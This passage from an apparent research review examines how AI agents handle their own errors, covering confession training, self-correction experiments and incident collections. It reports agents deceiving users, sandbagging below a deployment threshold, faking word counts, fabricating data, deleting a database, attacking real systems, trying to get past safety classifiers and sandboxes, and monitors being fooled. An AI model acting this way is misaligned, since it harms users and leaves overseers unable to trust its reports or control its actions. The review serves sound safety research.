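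The objection matters less where agents take over one another's work. UK AISI points out that an agent in a research company could inherit another model's trajectory. If that agent stopped and reported the sabotage, it would matter little whether it recognised the sabotage as someone else's.

### Does the model recognise the test?

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being evaluated. When asked, all four models in the institute's study could reliably tell the study's scenarios from real use.

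*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of the work and how the team tried to make it realistic. They studied Claude Code's requests to Anthropic and built an imitation of the product, in which another language model played the user and generated the results of each command. To check the imitation, they turned records of their own institute's use of Claude Code into task descriptions and ran those tasks through the simulation. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

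When the tests used sabotage scenarios instead of everyday tasks, the models could distinguish them from real use. The simulated environment was fairly convincing, so the models probably recognized the tests by the subject of the task, since few real users ask an agent to retrain its own successor while leaving it an easy opportunity to interfere.

Models volunteered their suspicions of being tested less often than they could confirm them. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures depend partly on how the researchers count. If the target model voiced suspicion, the model running the scenario could rewind the conversation and try a different approach, so the final version might contain no sign of the earlier suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore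 reported separate rates for the last branch, any branch and the average over all branches.

They also argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not invalidate the test if the task itself causes the suspicion. A model that met the same unusual task in real use would be just as suspicious, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. The incidents at Irregular lend this some support, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated.

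A model's belief that it is being tested can push its behaviour in either direction, as in Anthropic's simulated hacking scenario. A continuation rate of 7% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate in real use, and we can't tell which from how often models recognise the test.

### Training a model to confess

The interviews with o1 suggest that a model asked about its misconduct may simply deny it. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an attempt to change this by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer.

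A system message prompts the model to write the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

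In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count properly but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a careless grader that the lengths were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the model is unlikely to learn to cheat in the confession too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance. Training that rewards passing the tests then favours cheating. A false denial in the confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest admission gets more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the exact line where it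 cheated and the grader has only that one claim to check.

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

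Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI puts the average probability of a "false negative" at 4.4%. It defines this as the model failing to comply and then not confessing. On that wording, 4.4% is a share of all the runs, not the share of misconduct that went unconfessed. The second figure is the first divided by the rate of misconduct:

P(no confession | misconduct) = P(misconduct and no confession) / P(misconduct)

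The 4.4% is a share of all runs, so the share of misconduct left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the runs and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. Apollo's 99% for o1 is a share of misconduct cases only, so comparing it with 4.4% would exaggerate the improvement. The tests and questions also differed, and only a comparison of the same model with and without the training can show what the training achieved.

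Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training with a newer version of the method. Before training, the model often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved when it had. Training made it much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction. Its confessions about good behavior were mostly accurate even before training.

Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. In this test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. But the motive may be the most important part for someone deciding whether to trust the model, since deliberate wrong answers call for a different response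 from mistakes.

Other methods may also help. Anthropic compared ways of making models honest by testing them on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The most successful were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples of not deceiving people. An operator can add a prompt without retraining the model.

### What a confession leaves undone

OpenAI says of confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." In the terms used for the deleted Invoices folder, a confession is prompted disclosure. It doesn't halt the harmful action, because the system message requesting it arrives after the model has answered, and an agent may take hundreds of steps before then. It also doesn't repair any damage, because it is only a written report.

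Confession training doesn't discourage the original act either. Barak and colleagues compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the informant keeps the proceeds. They deliberately left out a penalty because it would give the model a reason to hide what it had done. Any reduction in misconduct therefore has to come from something else.

A confession can still lead to a reversal if somebody acts on it. An operator who asks for one after every reply could stop an agent before its next task or start restoring data while recovery is still possible. Replit's agent fabricated data for about four days before it deleted Lemkin's database, and honest reports during that time might have persuaded him to withdraw its access. But the confession has to reach the person who needs it. OpenAI found that models would admit in the confession to things they had hidden in the main answer, so a user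 who sees only the answer would not learn about them.

The method also hasn't been tested in the situations where agents have done the most damage. OpenAI calls it a proof of concept trained at a limited scale. Barak and colleagues don't yet know whether a model confesses as accurately about another model's transcript as about its own, which it would need to do when taking over another agent's unfinished work. They add that a model may answer honestly about the instructions it is asked to review but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

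Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised that it had done anything wrong. An agent that deleted the wrong folder without noticing could sincerely report that it had followed every instruction.

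## Experiments on how models treat their own errors

An agent can persist in a mistake even when it has no reason to conceal it. Experiments since 2023 have looked for the causes in how models process text. The proposed explanations differ on what would lead a model to correct itself, so they matter to anyone deciding whether to show a mistaken agent new evidence, tell it to reconsider or clear its history.

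### What the 2023 experiments found

In early experiments, researchers asked a model a reasoning question, then asked it to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. A model that reconsiders may also abandon a correct answer, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that accuracy fell when a user just challenged the model's answer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models had trouble finding errors but could fix them once told where they were.

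These results are a poor guide to current agents. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer and often correct themselves along the way. Agents also see the output of their commands at almost every step, while the early experiments withheld outside feedback. The old finding still supports the prediction that a tool result contradicting a mistake should help an agent more than an instruction to reflect.

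Better models may still have trouble correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis", under which stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to correct by reviewing its own work.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that fails to correct an error may not know the right answer, or it may know the answer and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The only difference is the marker showing whose turn it is.

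The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its rate of correct answers when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning switched on, with errors ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

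Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 12% accuracy to 87%, close to the 84% it reached with reasoning on. The model evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of mind. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

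Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he moved these into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest.

The result for "Wait" has a similar limit, because the word always followed a wrong answer. An operator who added it to every reply would also add it to correct answers, and the experiment didn't measure how many of those a model would abandon.

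### How earlier errors lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied what happens when a model's context already contains several mistakes. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

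To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong. The largest models were almost perfect when the history had no errors, so text length was not the main cause of their mistakes. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, including for larger models.

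Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

A made-up example shows how the risk of an error compounds over many steps. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing t steps without an error is 0.99^t. That chance falls below half at step 69 and is 37% at step 100.

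Now suppose that each error in the context adds another percentage point to the error rate. If m(t) is the average number of errors after t steps, then:

m(t + 1) = m(t) + 0.01 × (1 + m(t)), which gives m(t) = 1.01^t − 1

The average is now 1.7 errors after 100 steps and 6.3 after 200. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the error rate doesn't rise until the agent has made its first mistake. All the additional errors occur in runs that have already gone wrong, so an early correction prevents more errors than a late one, as long as it also removes the mistake's influence.

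Reasoning seems to protect against self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may make it less likely to continue the pattern in its context. Another possible reason they give is that the experiment removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each sum afresh. If that removal explains the protection, agents whose software keeps their earlier reasoning in the context may not be protected.

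Telling the models to recheck their previous total on every turn did not solve the problem. Google's Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks where the model does not need the older turns.

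The evidence from more realistic agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, often because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as failing to find an alternative. Self-conditioning might also explain why Claudius went back to offering discounts, if its context still contained earlier ones, but nobody has tested this.

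### Do models stick with a failing choice?

People sometimes put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, a participant invests in one of a company's two divisions, learns how that division performed, and then splits a second sum between the two. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated this experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

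Acting alone, o4-mini invested less after failure instead of escalating. It gave its chosen division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million when the division had done badly, compared with $14.41 million when it had done well. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, to a failing division that a predecessor had chosen. In another experiment, o4-mini advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it never supported the plan in 500 runs.

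The results were very different for groups, in which two models exchanged three rounds of messages about an investment that had gone badly. They escalated in 46.2% of runs when one made the decision and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. If that is right, asking a second agent for its opinion could entrench a mistake.

The group result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Barkett and colleagues report average sums for the model alone but escalation rates for the pairs, so their results for one model and two can't be compared directly. Their figures for the pairs are also inconsistent. They give the average share of money going to one division as 0.462 under a hierarchy and 0.992 among equals, identical to the escalation rates. They report an overall average of 0.487, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so it should be about 0.73. The study therefore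 can't settle whether the message board made OpenAI's agents more willing to attack Hugging Face.

Barkett and colleagues also got a single model to favour a failing division. They cast it as an executive who had championed the division for over two decades, and it gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a divorce and a child's college fees. The character's need to protect their income could explain the investment, and the researchers did not remove these pressures one at a time.

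Other work also suggests that models don't automatically share this human bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) proposed a test that attributes a bad decision either to the model or to someone else. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) looked for the closely related sunk-cost effect, in which past spending makes someone continue, and found none in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in any of 12 conditions, with 160 responses in each.

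In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested what agents do after a long stretch of fruitless work, which a question about a hypothetical investment may not reveal. The agents searched small collections of fictional documents. In one task, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the invented "Norwick Trials" had founded. Before it started, the researchers gave it a history of ten searches that followed the wrong person or, in other runs, an equally long history of irrelevant searches. The agent then had 12 searches or document openings to find a better route.

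The dead-end history made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search.

| Model | Switched after irrelevant searches | Switched after dead-end searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% |

The effect was small in most models, which usually changed direction. It doesn't seem to come from attachment to their own work. When Xiao and Yu described identical searches as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in any model. The dead-end history may have supplied names that the agent then searched for. The history also ended with a message telling the agent to continue from where it had left off, which could have made the dead end look like the user's preferred route.

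This is compatible with the self-correction blind spot. Tsui moved an error between the user's message and the model's reply, while Xiao and Yu put both descriptions in the user's message and changed only the wording. A model may respond to where a text appears in the conversation and ignore a statement about who produced it.

### Starting from another agent's failure

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes a test in which models continue from another model's failed attempts. Letta had OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out on a command line, and kept the failed attempts. It then gave stronger models the files gpt-4o-mini had altered and a record of its actions.

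The stronger models solved 26.3% of the original tasks on average but only 11.2% when they started from a failure. Part of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, because Letta excluded the ones gpt-4o-mini had solved, which were probably easier. The change in ranking is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on the original tasks but third at recovering from failures, where GPT-5 came first despite solving only 20.2% of the original tasks.

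Letta also varied what the agents inherited. They did best with only the altered files, worse when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but the full record was also longer, which could have contributed to the result. Letta also has a commercial interest in showing that agents need better memory management.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) uses errors that agents made during ordinary attempts at simulated tasks. In one, a customer-service agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line and receives a message that the command succeeded. The researchers restored 129 such situations to the point immediately after the error and had 12 models continue from there, with four levels of help.

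| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered | All models corrected the error | All models fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

A full recovery means correcting the error without damaging anything else and finishing the task. In the customer-service tasks, the agent must also tell the user about the error and make no false claims. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, performed best, but it was tested on only 75 of the 129 situations. In those of the 75 that had a proven fix, it fully recovered in 54% of runs when it had a plan. The overall rates are low partly because most of the other models were small or old and some errors were impossible to undo.

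Knowing the location of the error helped agents much less than the 2023 work on reasoning would suggest. A model can correct faulty reasoning by writing better reasoning, but an agent that has changed a customer's account also has to work out which commands will reverse the change.

The models also differed in how often they told the user about the error. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol disclosed it in 74% of its customer-service runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b disclosed it in 61% of its customer-service runs but corrected none of the errors. In one group of tasks, agents with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

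*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in records of agents using websites and desktop software. The agents resolved 725 of these errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. On largely the same tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 66%.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because the studies include different kinds of error. Duan and colleagues count slips such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar, which the next screen makes obvious. Dokme and colleagues study changes to stored data, which may produce a success message and no visible sign of trouble. The difference would make sense if agents correct themselves mainly when they see evidence of a mistake, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

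In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the researchers couldn't identify a point where the agent recognised its error. Sometimes the agent recovered just by continuing with the task. Such a recovery repairs the mistake but doesn't count as a reversal under the definition used for the deleted Invoices folder. The user may also never learn that anything went wrong.

### Which triggers should work?

Each explanation for persistence implies a different remedy, and researchers have tested some of them on agents.

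| Explanation | What should help | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks errors in its own reply | Presenting the error as somebody else's text | No direct test; Tsui's models answered questions without tools |
| Errors in the context lead to more errors | Removing the record of earlier errors | Letta's agents did better without the full record |
| The model is committed to its own choice | Attributing the choice to someone else | Xiao and Yu detected no effect |
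| The model lacks information about the error | New information, more than a prompt to reflect | Dokme and colleagues found that a notice did little and a repair plan helped |

Xiao and Yu also tested the last prediction. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, mainly because the model's searches turned up less evidence against it. In the 66 runs where the model opened a document supporting the correct answer, it never adopted the user's wrong answer.

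Some models discounted evidence they already had. MiniMax M2.5 gave the user's wrong answer in about 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document contradicting that answer. Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its targets were real is a more serious case.

Telling models to search for evidence against their leading answer had mixed effects. Qwen3-Next opened more of the documents that contradicted that answer, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. Z.AI's GLM-5 gained 30 points but opened hardly any more of these documents, so it may have made better use of what it read. MiniMax opened more of them, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Search agents can respond to an instruction by collecting new information, so the 2023 view that reflection without new information rarely helps is too simple for them.

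Advice from another model may also fail to help. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that judged whether a command-line agent should continue, investigate, recover or give up. The controllers made the agent more expensive to run without improving its success rate.

A repair plan tells the agent both what went wrong and how to fix it, so the success of these plans doesn't show that evidence alone would be enough. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to restart the same agent from the same mistake and give it either a tool result that contradicts its claim, an instruction to check its work, or a list of repair steps. None of these studies makes that comparison.

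## What collections of incidents say about frequency

Experiments measure how often a model corrects itself under conditions that researchers choose. They can't show how often agents reverse course in everyday use, because that also depends on how often agents make harmful mistakes and notice them. Some organisations have collected dozens of real incidents or searched millions of transcripts, but none of their results directly shows how often agents reverse course.

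### How cases become public

Users have little reason to report an agent that notices a wrong command, undoes it and finishes the job. Duan and colleagues found that agents resolved about half of their errors without help, and hardly anyone would have written about those errors outside a study. If an agent successfully hides a mistake, nobody knows to report it. Agents that do visible damage are the most likely to become known, especially if they confess in striking language or the user has an audience. Jason Lemkin, for example, was already posting almost daily about Replit's agent when it deleted his data.

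Suppose agents notice 10,000 of their own harmful mistakes. If the chance of a case becoming public depends on what the agent does next, the public cases can greatly distort how often agents appear to reverse their mistakes or double down.

| What the agent does | Actual cases | Chance of publication | Published cases | Share of published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the mistake early | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 9% |
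| Does damage, then confesses | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 57% |
| Persists openly | 500 | 4% | 20 | 23% |
| Conceals the mistake | 500 | 2% | 10 | 11% |

Suppose agents double down in 10% of actual cases but in 34% of published ones. In general, if an outcome makes up a share p of actual cases and has a chance r of publication, its share of published cases is p × r divided by the sum of p × r over all outcomes. Readers see only the published shares, and to calculate the actual ones they would need the values of r, which nobody has measured.

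### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report and adds new ones as it finds them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each case for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing methods less likely to get it caught. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

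Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. Some of the other 19 may involve deception without overreach, so the total number of deceptive incidents may be higher. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

Neither scale measures whether an agent stopped, repaired the damage or disclosed what it had done. An agent that confessed at once and one that said nothing but left its commands in the log could both score low on deception. METR's list also leaves out honest mistakes because it includes only deliberate acts. Gemini CLI's loss of Anurag Gupta's files would not qualify, however the agent responded afterwards.

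The 44 cases came from several sources, and METR chose them in different ways.

| Source | Incidents | How they entered the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept those with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies that took part in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

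METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only 18. If the reviewers favored deceptive cheating because it seemed more interesting than plain cheating, the list overstates how often cheating agents deceive. Nearly half of all the listed incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic may simply describe more incidents in detail than other companies do. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

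The scoring adds some uncertainty because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its tier, and seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card. When METR later used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, it found that Sol tended to favor the agent it was studying. Opus 4.7 might have the same bias.

METR also reports that none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs. On its own, this is weak evidence that agents can't do so, because an agent that had succeeded would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR's finding that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks is better evidence, because monitors can read that reasoning. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.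 METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. But Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to classify its attack as harmless, so access to the reasoning doesn't guarantee detection.

The security company Cyera, which sells tools for protecting company data, advertises a larger collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, with 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. This count can't be compared with METR's, because an agent can cause damage without meaning to. A list of damage also excludes any agent that caught its mistake in time. Cyera's cases are useful mainly as leads to the original reports, which might show what each agent did after the damage.

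### Searching millions of transcripts

A developer can search its own records instead of relying on publicized incidents, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It had identified the three incidents involving Irregular by the next day.

That search was fast partly because an AI agent did much of it, but it missed the batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes, many tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of agents working for other agents. Anthropic first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known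 incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is only a modest test of the method. A search with a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and these four may have been easier to find than most.

The search also had a narrow purpose. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could miss an agent that wiped a database on a sealed test machine. The second stage relied on Claude's judgement, which another model's excuses might sway. Anthropic did not report incidents below a certain level of seriousness. Like the July search, this one would not have counted agents that reached a real system and turned back.

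Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate that means little, because it depends on which transcripts are counted. The July review found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September the count was seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Claude's behaviour had not changed, but the rate fell nearly 3,000-fold because Anthropic had added many millions of transcripts in which the agent probably never had the chance to attack a stranger's computer. To learn how agents respond to finding a real target, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which an agent found one, and it has not published that number.

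### One stop in six runs

In one of the six runs in the July review, the model stopped because it judged its target to be real. That is 17%, but six runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

A 95% confidence interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For one stop in six, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method finds its upper end by asking how high the true rate p could be before one stop or fewer became a 2.5% event:

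(1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.64

The lower end is the rate at which one stop or more would be a 2.5% event:

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.004

The interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. Models might almost never stop in such situations, or they might stop more often than not.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes six independent runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise in four of them and came across the same real company each time. Whatever led it to continue in one run, such as the company's matching name, was present in the other three, so the four runs provide less information than four independent runs would. If the four count as a single observation, the result is one stop in three observations, and the interval widens to between 0.8% and 91%.

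A wider confidence interval still doesn't correct for how Anthropic found the runs. The calculation treats them as a random sample of occasions when an agent met a real target, but Anthropic selected runs in which the agent had already gained unauthorised access. If an agent had recognised a real company's website and left it alone in ten other runs, the stopping rate would be 11 in 16, or 69%, which is outside the original interval of 0.4% to 64%.

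The interval also can't be applied to ordinary tasks, such as tidying a folder, which share few of the conditions in these runs. The agents were told to break into a computer and were told, falsely, that they had no internet access. They ran without the usual misuse filters. Anthropic says the runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic thinks the misconduct is unlikely to arise when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its simulated coding tasks give some reason for doubt, because several models also tried to escape their sandboxes in those. The coding tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and Anthropic says of its simulated hacking scenario that it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real use. Without that number, nobody can use the rate in a test to work out the rate for customers.

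### Counts from monitoring and training

Monitoring everyday work should be a better guide to ordinary use. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found such attempts in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and Mythos 5's rate was similar.

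A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take more than a thousand. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of containing an attempt, a task of 1,000 completions would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The true share of tasks with an attempt is probably much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and attempts are likely to cluster in tasks where the agent meets an obstacle. But for a user who cares about whole tasks, a rate per completion can understate how common misconduct is.

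The figure also covers only attempts, and doesn't separate out those that Opus 5 later reported or abandoned. No developer appears to have published a count of unprompted disclosures or reversals in monitored use.

Monitors may also detect some outcomes more often than others. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident in which the internal research model eventually stopped. The monitor would have flagged it, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The same monitor missed nearly everything that Mythos 5 did. A company that relied on this monitor would detect agents that recognise harm more often than agents that explain it away, so its records would make agents look more candid than they are.

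The closest thing to a published rate of rationalisation comes from Anthropic, which used a language model to flag training episodes in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The share of episodes flagged ranged from 1.7% to 4.1% across five models and three stages of training, and these episodes were mostly mild. In 42.1% of its flagged episodes, Mythos 5 reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing, and in 18.6% it made up an excuse to give up.

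One small category, which Anthropic calls "rationalizing after the fact", closely matches doubling down after a mistake. In Anthropic's example, Mythos 5 realised that it had used a method its instructions prohibited, decided it was too late to change and carried on. Anthropic puts this category at 0.1% of the flagged episodes. Since it flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes, that is roughly two or three episodes in every 100,000.

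That estimate is rough, because 0.1% is rounded and Anthropic urges caution about absolute rates from a single classifier. The categories add up to about 100%, which suggests that each episode was assigned to only one, so similar cases may be counted in the larger categories. More importantly, Anthropic didn't count the episodes in which the model realised it had broken a rule and corrected the problem. Mythos 5 doubled down about half the time after such a realisation if there were also two or three of those episodes per 100,000, but almost never if there were 200.

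METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would examine how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, check whether it tried to deceive anyone, and run classifiers over training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. Such investigations could explain why an agent doubled down, but the worst incidents would again be a poor sample for estimating how often agents do so. To estimate that, a developer could take a random sample of transcripts from ordinary use, find every passage in which an agent wrote that it had made a harmful mistake, and record whether it then halted, repaired the damage, told the user or carried on. This count would still miss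 cases where an agent concealed its mistake and left no written trace.
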